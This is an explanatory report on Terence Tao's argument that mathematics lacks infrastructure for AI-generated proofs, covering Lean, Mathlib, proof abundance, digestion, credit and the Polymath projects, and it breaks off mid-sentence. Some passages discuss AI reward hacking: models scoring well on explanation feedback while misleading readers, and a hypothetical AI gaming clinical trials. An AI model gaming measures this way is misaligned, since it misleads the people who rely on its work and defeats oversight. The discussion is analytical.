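# Terence Tao and the missing infrastructure for human-AI collaboration in mathematics

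## Background: proofs, proof assistants and AI in mathematics

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2006. He organizes open collaborations, in which anyone can take on part of a proof, and he was one of the first mathematicians of his standing to use Lean, a program that checks proofs. AI systems can now write proofs, and check them with programs like Lean, faster than people can read them. Tao argues that mathematics lacks much of the infrastructure it would need to handle that work, because its journals, forums, libraries and rewards developed around people working alone or in small groups.

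### How mathematicians have checked proofs

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. Research mathematicians have usually worked out proofs alone or in teams of two or three, written them up in prose and symbols, and sent the paper to a journal. The editor then asks one or more specialists, called referees, whether the result is correct and worth publishing. Referees seldom verify every line, so much of the checking happens in seminars, in correspondence, and years later when somebody tries to build on the theorem.

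Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, describes this culture in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a deduction is a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists it unless the argument leaves no choice. An author writing alone plays both parts, while at a seminar the audience acts as the skeptic. Friedman's teachers routinely challenged his claims as part of his training, mostly without really doubting them.

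Proofs need skeptical readers because one wrong step can ruin them. Unlike a historian's argument, which may mostly survive one bad source, a proof that relies on a false lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof) fails until someone repairs it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives the example of a paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations, which splits into five or six parts that hardly depend on one another. The stress comes at the end, when all the parts have to fit together and a mistake in any one can invalidate the whole proof.

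Mathematicians who collaborate have to trust one another or check one another's work. Two old colleagues can manage this, but fifty strangers need somebody to read everything that comes in, and this limited earlier attempts at mass collaboration. The Polymath Project, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started in 2009, invited anyone to work on a problem in the comments of a blog. It produced new theorems, but as Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, a moderator had to check all the work by hand. Tao, who led some of these projects, came to think that a computer would have to do the checking. On a panel of prizewinners in November 2014, he predicted projects with hundreds of mathematicians and with computers in place of referees. The panel's moderator and the other laureates found the idea preposterous.

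### What a proof assistant does

About a century ago David Hilbert gave a definition of proof strict enough for a machine to apply. In Nesterov's version, from *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each entry Aᵢ must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if the list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next entry may be "n is even".

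Checking such a list takes patience but no insight, because the checker only has to confirm that the two entries each line needs appear earlier in the list. Writing the list is the hard part, because mathematicians leave out nearly all of these lines in a proof on paper and expect readers to supply them.

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and checks every logical step. Examples include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (called Coq until recently). Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft and persuaded the company to make open-source (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean uses type theory rather than literally using Hilbert's lists. In type theory, every object has a type, such as "natural number" or "function". A statement is itself a type,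 and a proof of it is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. Mathematics based on set theory can still be done this way. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into this kind of type theory and, with some extra axioms, back again.

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
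```

- `theorem` marks the start of a statement that comes with a proof.
- `add_nothing` is a name the author makes up, so that later proofs can cite the result.
- `(n : Nat)` means "let n be any natural number", that is, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The colon reads as "is a".
- The colon after the bracket separates the set-up from the claim, which is `n + 0 = n`.
- `:=` means "and here is the proof".
- `rfl`, short for reflexivity, is the whole proof. It works when both sides turn out to be the same thing once Lean has unfolded the definitions. Lean defines addition by what happens to the second number: adding 0 to n gives n, and adding one more than m gives one more than n + m. So n + 0 is n by definition.

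Swapping the order gives the claim `0 + n = n`. On paper nobody would notice a difference, but in Lean `rfl` fails, because the definition of addition covers the case where the second number is 0, and here the second number is the unknown n. The author has to prove the claim by induction (show it for 0, then show that if it holds for one number it holds for the next) or cite an existing proof by replacing `rfl` with `Nat.zero_add n`, the name of that result in Lean's own library.

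In October 2023, when he was starting out with Lean, Tao set out to formalize a ten-page proof about Maclaurin's inequality. He expected it to take perhaps a week, but it took nearly a month. Hartnett writes that the hard parts were easy to formalize, while the simple ones took a surprising amount of work. Tao had to find a lemma for the fact that three numbers greater than 1 have a sum of at least 3, and his code kept failing because he hadn't specified whether a given 3 was an integer, a natural number or a real number.

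When Lean checks a file without finding an error, the file "compiles". That is strong evidence for whatever the file states, but the statement may not be the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard, one of Lean's best-known advocates, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes it in Lean for all natural numbers a, b, c and n. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because no proof of the statement will ever compile. If a mistake instead made the statement too easy, the proof would compile and the mistake would go unnoticed. Somebody therefore still has to read the code to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem,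 which is called statement fidelity. Buzzard also notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error in the checking itself.

Friedman argues that Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but that a person who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on authority and has not done the skeptic's work. This seems weak as an objection about truth, since mathematicians have always cited published theorems whose proofs they never read, and Lean checks proofs more thoroughly than most referees do. It is stronger as an objection about understanding, because the fact that a file compiles doesn't explain why the theorem holds.

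### Mathlib, formalization and autoformalization

Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics as code that a proof assistant accepts. It used to be very slow. By Hales's account, formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres in three-dimensional space, took about 20 work-years and roughly 500,000 lines of code.

A shared library makes formalizing proofs less painful, because nobody has to prove the same background facts twice. Lean's library is Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off from Lean's core library in 2017 and which volunteers have maintained and extended since. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it.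 Taylor says the library covers most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics. Formalization is harder outside those areas. For example, Mathlib does not yet have all the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and Buzzard describes an attempt at the statement alone that runs to over 10,000 lines.

In 2026 AI took over much of this work. Autoformalization is formalization by an AI system, which reads a paper and writes the proof in Lean or another proof assistant. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize most of the prime number theorem, though people had to help whenever the AI got stuck. A year later Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines.

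The change also affected ordinary mathematicians. Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in it. In February 2026 a former colleague suggested trying language models on their joint papers, and within a month two of the papers were in Lean. The code was very poor then, but Taylor says it has improved dramatically since. He also uses semi-autoformalization, in which a person guides the definitions and statements and the model does the rest. About ten hours of class time taught him enough Lean to check that the AI had formalized his papers correctly. He still thinks formalizing by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces the author to look for the best way to state and prove it.

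Proof assistants also help AI systems find new proofs. Language models make mistakes, and an expert can spend hours on a plausible proof with a hidden error. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had models write their proofs in Lean. In the simplest set-up, the model writes an attempt, Lean checks it, and the model tries again until a proof compiles or the budget runs out. Their best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The simple loop solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

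### Repositories and continuous integration

People who formalize proofs together keep their code in a repository, often on GitHub, which is a shared folder with a record of who changed what and when. Serious projects also use continuous integration, which means a server automatically compiles the project with each proposed change. If any proof stops working, the server flags the change, and the maintainers leave it out until someone fixes the problem.

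In a Lean project, the leader can accept a stranger's proof of a lemma without reading it, as long as the lemma states what it should and the server reports no errors. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof in Lean. A file that contains it compiles with a warning, so the leader can state a lemma before anybody has proved it, and other people can use it in the meantime. The chore of checking contributions by hand held back the Polymath Project. When Tao invited volunteers to formalize one of his own results in November 2023, Lean checked their proofs for him.

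The server cannot check whether a definition is sensible, whether the code is readable or whether the library already has the same lemma under another name. People review those things, which takes longer.

### What AI systems could do by December 2026

By December 2026 AI systems could find and formalize proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. As recently as July 2025, it was news that several models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On September 8, 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, with a Lean formalization, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that the result shows the equations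 for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. Less famous results have become routine. Avigad observed in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that AI now easily generates the kind of result that would have made a respectable publication a year earlier.

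Much of this took little expert help. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at a cost of $10 million or more, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. Most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), and the average one used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. Still, many problems remain unsolved. OpenAI had given its model around 4,000 problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), so roughly nine in ten yielded no published result. By Pagel's tally in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*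 (2026), four of the seven Millennium problems were open at the end of November. People had also yet to understand most of what the machines had proved. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 October results, if and when they understood them.

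## What Tao says is missing

Digestion is Tao's term for the work that mathematicians still have to do on those October results. He divides solving a problem into three stages. Generation means finding a complete proof, and verification means checking that it has no errors. Digestion means understanding the proof well enough to explain its main ideas, how it connects to earlier work, how somebody might have thought of it and which questions it opens up. AI has made generation and verification much faster, but Tao argues that digestion has hardly sped up at all. Most of what he says mathematics lacks follows from that.

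Tao made this argument in a keynote at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026. The text of the talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, is an unofficial transcript with errors in names and numbers, such as a problem numbered 11196 on a website that lists about a thousand. But its main ideas match The Stanford Daily's independent report, *Like space aliens landing* (2026). In August he published an essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians.

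### From proof scarcity to proof abundance

Until recently, proving an open problem was hard and usually took an expert. Tao calls this proof scarcity, and thinks journals, prizes, hiring and the custom of crediting whoever proves a theorem first all grew up around it. In the slides for *Math 2.0* (2026), a public lecture he gave at Caltech in October, he gives three reasons why mathematics suited AI so well. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one. A proof needs no laboratory and no data from the physical world. An enormous amount of the research literature is already online. AI companies therefore worked on mathematics before subjects that lack one of these features.

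Scarcity has given way to what Tao calls proof abundance, meaning that proofs now arrive much faster than mathematicians can deal with them. He notes in his slides that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. The August essay cites First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In its second batch, experts graded four systems' answers to ten problems. At least one system passed on seven of them, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

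Until about 2025, finding, checking and understanding a proof were all about equally hard. Tao explained at Stanford that somebody who spent several months finding a proof had generally also done most of the work of checking and understanding it. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for finding proofs and mostly get the checking and understanding as well. Now an AI can find and check a proof that nobody understands, including the person who typed the prompt. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". His test for whether somebody has really solved a problem is whether anyone can give a talk about the proof and take questions.

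In the essay, Tao splits digestion into three further steps. Somebody writes the proof up clearly, other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work, and eventually textbooks present it in its natural generality, with the right proof instead of the first one. He expects a queue before every step. Proofs will pile up faster than anyone can check them, checked proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and so on down to published papers that nobody has time to work into a theory. He considers the textbook step the slowest and the most valuable, and notes that AI systems learned their mathematics from the material it produced.

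Mathematicians have always had to digest other people's proofs. A listener at Stanford brought up Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of any finite length. The first proof was complicated and opaque, and later, more illuminating proofs, including one by Timothy Gowers, became famous in their own right. Tao agreed, and said a hard first proof can inspire better ones just because people then know the theorem is true. But he worries that if 10 or 100 results of that size arrive and there is only one Gowers to digest them, most will have to wait.

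### Explicit and implicit goals

A research project has an explicit goal, such as proving a certain conjecture. Tao says that projects also have implicit goals, which nobody had to name because people reached them along the way. Project members learn which earlier papers matter, which technique deals with which difficulty and what to ask next. They and the readers of their paper also get better at solving problems.

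AI can reach the explicit goal and miss the unstated ones. Tao's example is a ten-page proof that GPT, OpenAI's model, wrote for one of Erdős's problems. The proof is correct, but one of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers, derived from scratch and without its name. A human author would have cited the theorem. A reader who doesn't recognize it will mistake this small ingredient for a core part of the argument.

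The essay explains this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Solving open problems used to be a fair proxy for the other things mathematicians wanted, because work on a hard problem also produced new techniques and trained new people. Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to break the proxy. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. AI companies can also profit from achievements that make good benchmarks and headlines.

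Proof assistants don't help much with the implicit goals. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell". A good argument has a strategy that a reader can follow, and it makes clear which steps are the hard ones. An AI trained only to be formally correct could produce what they call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight.

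Tao concedes that better prompts can fix some of this. Asking the model to cite its sources and identify which lemma is new would remove much of the trouble with the Mertens proof, but no prompt can make the user a better mathematician. His argument is therefore stronger about training people than about the quality of written proofs, which was already improving when he made it.

### The incentive gap

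In mathematics, most of the credit goes to whoever is first, so others have little reason to clean up the result afterwards. Tao calls this the incentive gap, and his main example comes from formalization, which he divides into two kinds. In "merely true" formalization, the only aim is to confirm that a theorem holds, even if the code is ugly. In multi-objective formalization, people also want the code to be readable, reusable and compatible with other code. When he spoke, he thought that AI could do the first kind on its own, but that in the second, people had to direct the work and give AI only small, well-defined tasks.

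Achieving the explicit goal of a formalization project can make its implicit goals harder to reach. Suppose an AI formalizes the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans a huge number of papers, in a million lines of tangled code. Mathematicians would benefit from knowing that the theorem is true. But a team that wanted to write a well-structured version could no longer be the first to formalize it, and Tao expects that far fewer people would volunteer. Those who did would be tempted to copy pieces of the messy version.

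The gap is older than AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He had already left academia and founded a startup, and he hoped somebody younger would write up the result. Nobody did, and Bessis thinks that by claiming it he had destroyed the incentive to do so. But the later proofs of Szemerédi's theorem show that a second proof can make a career if the theorem is famous enough and the proof has new ideas in it. Tidying someone else's code rarely involves a famous theorem or new ideas, so the gap is probably widest there.

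Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who was first and more about exposition, refereeing and writing reference works. Others have made more specific proposals. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggested in a guest post on Tao's blog (2026) that novel and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit, as new proofs have. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT propose in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) to drop the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to hire people based partly on talks, discussion and oral examination.

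Tao's rule in the essay is that nobody should publish a result, even one verified by a proof assistant, unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This is hard to reconcile with his remark at Stanford that the first person to prove a theorem is often not the best placed to explain it. A specialist might be able to explain an AI's proof within a week even if its author doesn't understand it, but the specialist has to see it first. A milder rule would let authors post such a proof and would count the problem as solved only once somebody could explain it.

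### Cars on old streets

Tao compares AI to the automobile. He said at Stanford that journals, classes, textbooks and refereeing are like streets laid out before there were cars. Building faster cars, or cars that carry more people, tends to make traffic worse in such a city, and the streets may end up carrying fewer people in total. Moving one person quickly is a different problem from moving a whole population. Similarly, a better model can solve one more problem without helping mathematicians absorb the solution.

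Tao wants mathematics to develop some kinds of research that suit machines, much as cities built freeways for cars. His main example is a large set of small problems whose answers a proof assistant can check. In his Equational Theories Project, volunteers and programs settled 22 million questions in algebra, and nobody had to read each answer. A follow-up competition asks entrants to get cheap open models to answer such questions and to supply proofs in Lean.

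He also suggested a freeway inside traditional mathematics, in explicit analytic number theory. Researchers in this field work out the exact constants in theorems about numbers, for example that a bound holds for every n above 10⁴⁶. If someone improves one constant, others that depend on it should improve too, like cells in a spreadsheet. People find the recalculation tedious and learn little from it, so Tao would happily hand it to AI.

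Tao wants mathematicians to decide which parts of their subject will allow unrestricted AI, which will allow some, and which will allow none, much as cities keep cars out of some places. In the August essay he recommends tight restrictions for much of the training of young mathematicians, because correct homework doesn't make anyone a mathematician. Two websites show the trade-off. MathOverflow, where researchers ask each other questions, restricts AI heavily and gets few AI contributions. The Erdős problems site welcomes some kinds of AI work and has more solutions, but also a backlog of proofs that still need to be read.

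### Two workflows that barely meet

People who formalize a theorem together discuss it in a chat forum, claim lemmas and submit code through GitHub. An autonomous agent works through the whole paper alone. If it gets stuck, Tao said, it doesn't post a question in the forum and wait for an answer. It may also split the proof into different lemmas from the group's, write in another style, and prove nearly the same statement several times where a person would prove one general version. The group may struggle to use its code even when it all compiles.

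Tao called the two workflows almost disjoint. They overlapped only on a small scale, when one person claimed a lemma, worked on it privately with an AI and brought the result back to the group. Sometimes the AI reported that the lemma was false because someone had stated it incorrectly in Lean, and the group then had to discuss what the statement should have been.

Tao blamed both the developers, who had trained the agents mainly to produce code that compiles, and the forums and repositories, which were built for people. Better training could fix the first problem, and an agent that asks good questions in a chat forum doesn't seem far-fetched. But that agent would still add work for the people who answer, unless other agents could answer most of its questions.

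### How his view moved

When Tao predicted in 2014 that computers would replace referees, he thought mathematicians lacked a way to trust strangers' proofs. The tools for that came gradually. In September 2024, after trying one of OpenAI's models on hard problems, he said it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", as Nicholson (2026) recalls on OpenAI's site. In January 2025 the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* opened with his article "Machine-Assisted Proof". Michael Harris, a mathematician critical of the profession's enthusiasm for AI, suspected in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* that the society had timed the article for its annual meeting, whose official theme was AI.

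By March 2026 Tao was calling the models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. That month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, much as the internet did with communication, and that the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them. In their paper from the same month, Tao and Klowden defended AI as a natural extension of earlier tools, provided that people direct its use toward human needs. They expected mathematicians to specialize more, with some using AI to prove results and others proposing new directions. They also expected AI to make formalization much easier. At the time, formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it on paper.

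At Stanford a few weeks later, Tao had turned from checking to digestion and the institutions around it. The August essay addressed the more basic question of what mathematicians want from solving problems. In September he and 24 other Fields medalists signed a declaration, which he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It says that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and the people who do it.

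Tao planned his October Caltech lecture more than a year in advance, under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", for delivery in May. By the time he gave it, he had changed much of the content and renamed it "Math 2.0", according to his post on the lecture. "Math 1.0" is mathematics under proof scarcity, and Math 2.0 is a future in which AI helps to sustain both the mathematical community and the understanding that lets people apply mathematics safely. His slides now call further blind optimization of problem-solving "actively harmful", though he still wants to use AI. Christoph Brune and Tim van Erven have adopted his terms in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (2026), a November draft that bases its plans for Dutch mathematics on proof abundance and Math 2.0.

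### Could AI do the digesting too?

A listener at Stanford asked Tao whether developers could use human feedback to train AI to digest proofs as well as find and check them. In this method, people score a model's explanations and training pushes the model toward higher scores. Tao said no, because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. He expects papers that seem to explain a proof, with the right references and headings, but mislead readers about what matters. He would use AI graders to filter out bad papers, but not as the main defense.

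His second reason is that digestion takes time. The importance of some papers only becomes clear years later, when somebody connects them to another field, so nobody could have scored them correctly when they appeared. He gave Patel the example of Copernicus's model of the planets, which was simpler than Ptolemy's but made worse predictions until Kepler improved it. A judge who scored theories on accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model.

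When people write up a proof, the difficult parts usually leave traces, such as an apology to the reader or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. The essay also raises the concern that AI can polish these traces away, leaving a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

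These are good reasons to distrust a score for digestion, but weaker reasons to think that AI can't digest proofs. Reward hacking is a problem with a training method, and a model may learn to explain proofs well from everything else it learns, without anyone scoring its explanations. Tao's essay has some evidence for this. The experts in First Proof graded exposition as well as correctness, and they still passed at least one answer to seven of the ten problems. Ten problems is a small sample, and a readable answer is only the first step of digestion, but it is the step Tao had said AI does badly.

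Predictions about what AI can't do in mathematics have also become outdated quickly. In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach for fully autonomous AI, though they thought AI could soon help people greatly with them. They warned that events might overtake their claims, and six months later OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with little expert help. At the congress in July, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proofs and would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Finding the right definition is a large part of getting a theorem ready for the textbooks.

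Tao's argument is stronger if digestion means that people come to understand the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same Stanford symposium that people may soon outsource thinking, but that "you have to do the understanding for yourself", as The Stanford Daily reported. AI could shorten the time it takes to understand each proof, perhaps by a lot, so Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to use it to interpret what other AI systems have proved. But even an excellent explanation takes time to read, and the number of specialists is limited.

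The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people need to understand proofs because without understanding they can't work out what to ask for. At Caltech, Tao gave the example of an AI that designs a cancer treatment from unknown chemicals, as 文婷 reports in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (2026). In his example, Lean verifies the reasoning and the treatment passes its clinical trials, but nobody knows whether the AI found a cure or a way to game the trials. Most patients would want at least one expert to understand the treatment before they received it. But doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, so successful trials can be enough when people trust the trials. Cohn's argument depends on people asking better questions than machines. If Tsimerman is right, that may not last, and the case for human understanding will rest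 more on curiosity and on people's wish to be able to check what machines do on their behalf.

### Does the car analogy hold?

The traffic analogy fits the places in mathematics where proofs wait for a person, such as a referee or a volunteer on the Erdős site. Cars slow each other down because they share a road, and proofs do so when they need the same reader. A million unread proofs on a server do no harm to a mathematician who ignores them. Large sets of machine-checked problems don't cause jams either, since hardly anything in them has to wait for a reader.

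Tao is just as worried that AI is using up open problems. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in September, he wrote that AI was mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumor that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first, so researchers have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. The road analogy doesn't cover this, because wider roads wouldn't help. Mathematicians would need something more like the rules for a shared fishery, under which people agree to leave some problems alone for a while.

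The comparison also treats a solved problem as a destination, and how a driver gets there doesn't matter much. But mathematicians often gain more from the attempt than from the answer. In 文婷's account of his Caltech lecture, Tao made a better comparison, likening open problems to lighthouses. They guide people through the surrounding country, but reaching one doesn't mean that anyone has explored the land around it. He also compared thinking to exercise, which people have to seek out once food and transport are plentiful. That makes the pedestrian areas the most important part of the car analogy, because people there walk for the sake of walking.

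### The seven components

In the August essay, Tao declined to propose a full program and listed some existing projects, including Mathlib, the Erdős problems database, a video journal for research talks and a registry of formalized proofs. His requests there and elsewhere amount to roughly seven components. The grouping and order are this report's own.

1. Checking: proof assistants confirm that proofs are correct, and people confirm that the formal statements mean what they should.
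2. Shared libraries: mathematicians keep formal results in common collections like Mathlib, in a form general enough for others to reuse.
3. Division of work: project leaders split large problems into small tasks that strangers and AI agents can claim, and the pieces fit together afterwards.
4. Exchange of partial results: researchers have places to publish partial progress and failed attempts. Tao would also like a semi-formal language for the way scientists actually talk to each other.
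5. Digestion: people have the time and the venues to explain proofs, referee them and work them into textbooks.
6. Credit: mathematicians earn recognition for explaining, refereeing and cleaning up as well as for being first.
7. Separate spaces for human and machine work: each community decides where AI may work freely, where it may help and where only people take part.

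## Polymath and the Freiman–Ruzsa formalization: dividing a proof among many people

Mathematicians were dividing proofs among strangers well before AI could write proofs. The best-documented case is Polymath 8, which grew out of Gowers's blog experiment and worked on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013 and 2014. Tao did much of the organizing. In November 2023 he led another open project, the Freiman–Ruzsa formalization, which divided the work in a similar way but used the computer program Lean to check it.

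### How Polymath 8 worked

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had proved any finite bound before, and Zhang remarked that his could be lowered.

Zhang's proof uses lists of whole numbers such as (0, 2, 6). Adding the same number n to every entry sometimes gives only primes. For example, n = 11 gives 11, 13 and 17. The list (0, 2, 4) almost never works, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Mathematicians call a list admissible if no prime always divides at least one of the sums in this way. Zhang showed that for any admissible list with k = 3,500,000 entries, there are infinitely many n for which at least two of the sums are prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the first and last entries of the list,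 so a narrower list gives a smaller bound.

The bound therefore came from a chain of calculations. Estimates of how evenly the primes are spread go into a sieve, a weighted way of counting primes. The sieve determines how small k can be, and k determines how narrow the list can be. Somebody could improve one step and pass on the result without understanding the others. Partial progress counted because every improvement that lowered the bound was a new theorem.

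Individuals began lowering the bound within a week or two of Zhang's announcement, and others soon posted further improvements in the comments under a blog post by the mathematician Kim Morrison. By June 4, when Tao (2013) posted his *Polymath proposal*, the bound was down to 4,802,222. He proposed to lower it further and to clarify Zhang's argument. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (2014), the participants' account, describes how the work split into three discussions and then, by the second week of June, into five groups. Two groups improved different estimates, a third combined them, a fourth used the result to get a smaller k, and the fifth looked for a narrower list. Tao called this arrangement "a sort of factory production line", and for several weeks the bound fell daily.

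Polymath8's wiki page, *Bounded gaps between primes*, had a public table of "world records". A database at MIT stored the narrowest known admissible list of k integers for each k up to 5,000. A few lines of code converted a better estimate into a new k.

| Bound on the gap | k | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 59,470,640 | 3,500,000 | Morrison found a narrower list by computer |
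| 48,112,378 | 2,947,442 | Numerical tuning gave a smaller k |
| about 390,000 | 34,429 | Participants found the best weights for the sieve |
| 4,680 | 632 | Better estimates ended the first phase |
| 600 | 105 | James Maynard introduced a new sieve |
| 246 | 50 | Polymath and Maynard improved his sieve together |

The participants' paper on the first phase was 163 pages long, compared with 53 for Zhang's original. Tao noted that nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

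Maynard had stayed out of the first phase to avoid competing with it. In October 2013, working alone on an older idea of his, he found a sieve that didn't need the difficult estimates the groups had spent months on. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. This fits Tao's remark at Stanford that Polymath projects excelled at breadth rather than deep new insights. An open crowd was likely to include somebody who knew the relevant lemma from another field, but less likely to replace the whole approach.

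At some stages, partial progress also stopped improving the bound. Under an unproven assumption about how the primes are spread, Maynard's method gave a bound of 12, the width of the narrowest admissible list of five numbers. To reduce the list to four numbers and the bound to 8, the participants had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. For weeks it rose slowly, from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, while the bound stayed at 12. Then a new trick brought it to 2.018. A similar effort for three numbers ended with a bound of 6, the width of (0, 2, 6).

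### Why Polymath projects faded

Mathematicians ran about 15 Polymath projects, and few went as well as this one. Tao says this was because they didn't scale. A moderator had to check the work by hand, handle hundreds of comments, and gently persuade people that their answers were wrong, which was close to a full-time job. Blogs and wikis had no version control, so there was no shared master copy showing who had changed what. Many projects shrank to a traditional collaboration of three or four people once one approach looked promising.

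Polymath 8 avoided some of this because a computer could check part of the work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who specialized in a different area, joined after noticing that the search for narrow lists was a self-contained problem. A program can test whether a list is admissible, so nobody had to trust a stranger's claim that it was. The long analytic arguments still had to be checked by people such as Gergely Harcos, who read the posts line by line, much like an early referee.

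Several projects stalled because their ideas ran into obstacles and people lost interest, which better checking wouldn't have prevented. Participants also had career reasons to stay away. Maynard, who had no permanent job, and Pace Nielsen, who didn't yet have tenure, both knew that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit. Nielsen also warned newcomers that everyone can see their mistakes. The participants had meant to publish their recollections under the collective pen name D.H.J. Polymath, but the journal asked for their real names.

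### Formalizing the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

On November 9, 2023, Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or PFR, which the computer scientist Katalin Marton had formulated. The conjecture concerns sets of strings of n bits, added position by position without carrying, so that 011 + 001 = 010. The set {000, 001, 010, 011} is a subspace because adding any two of its members gives another member. Adding the members of a typical set produces many new strings. Roughly, the theorem is that a set that produces few new strings must be close to a subspace. Precisely, suppose that A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has at most K times as many members as A. Then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A cover A.

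Tao's co-authors weren't especially interested in learning Lean, so on November 13 he asked for volunteers in a Lean chat group. Yaël Dillies, a PhD student, had the project running within 48 hours. It used a blueprint, a method for which the mathematician Patrick Massot had built the software in 2020. After some improvising, the work settled into a routine:

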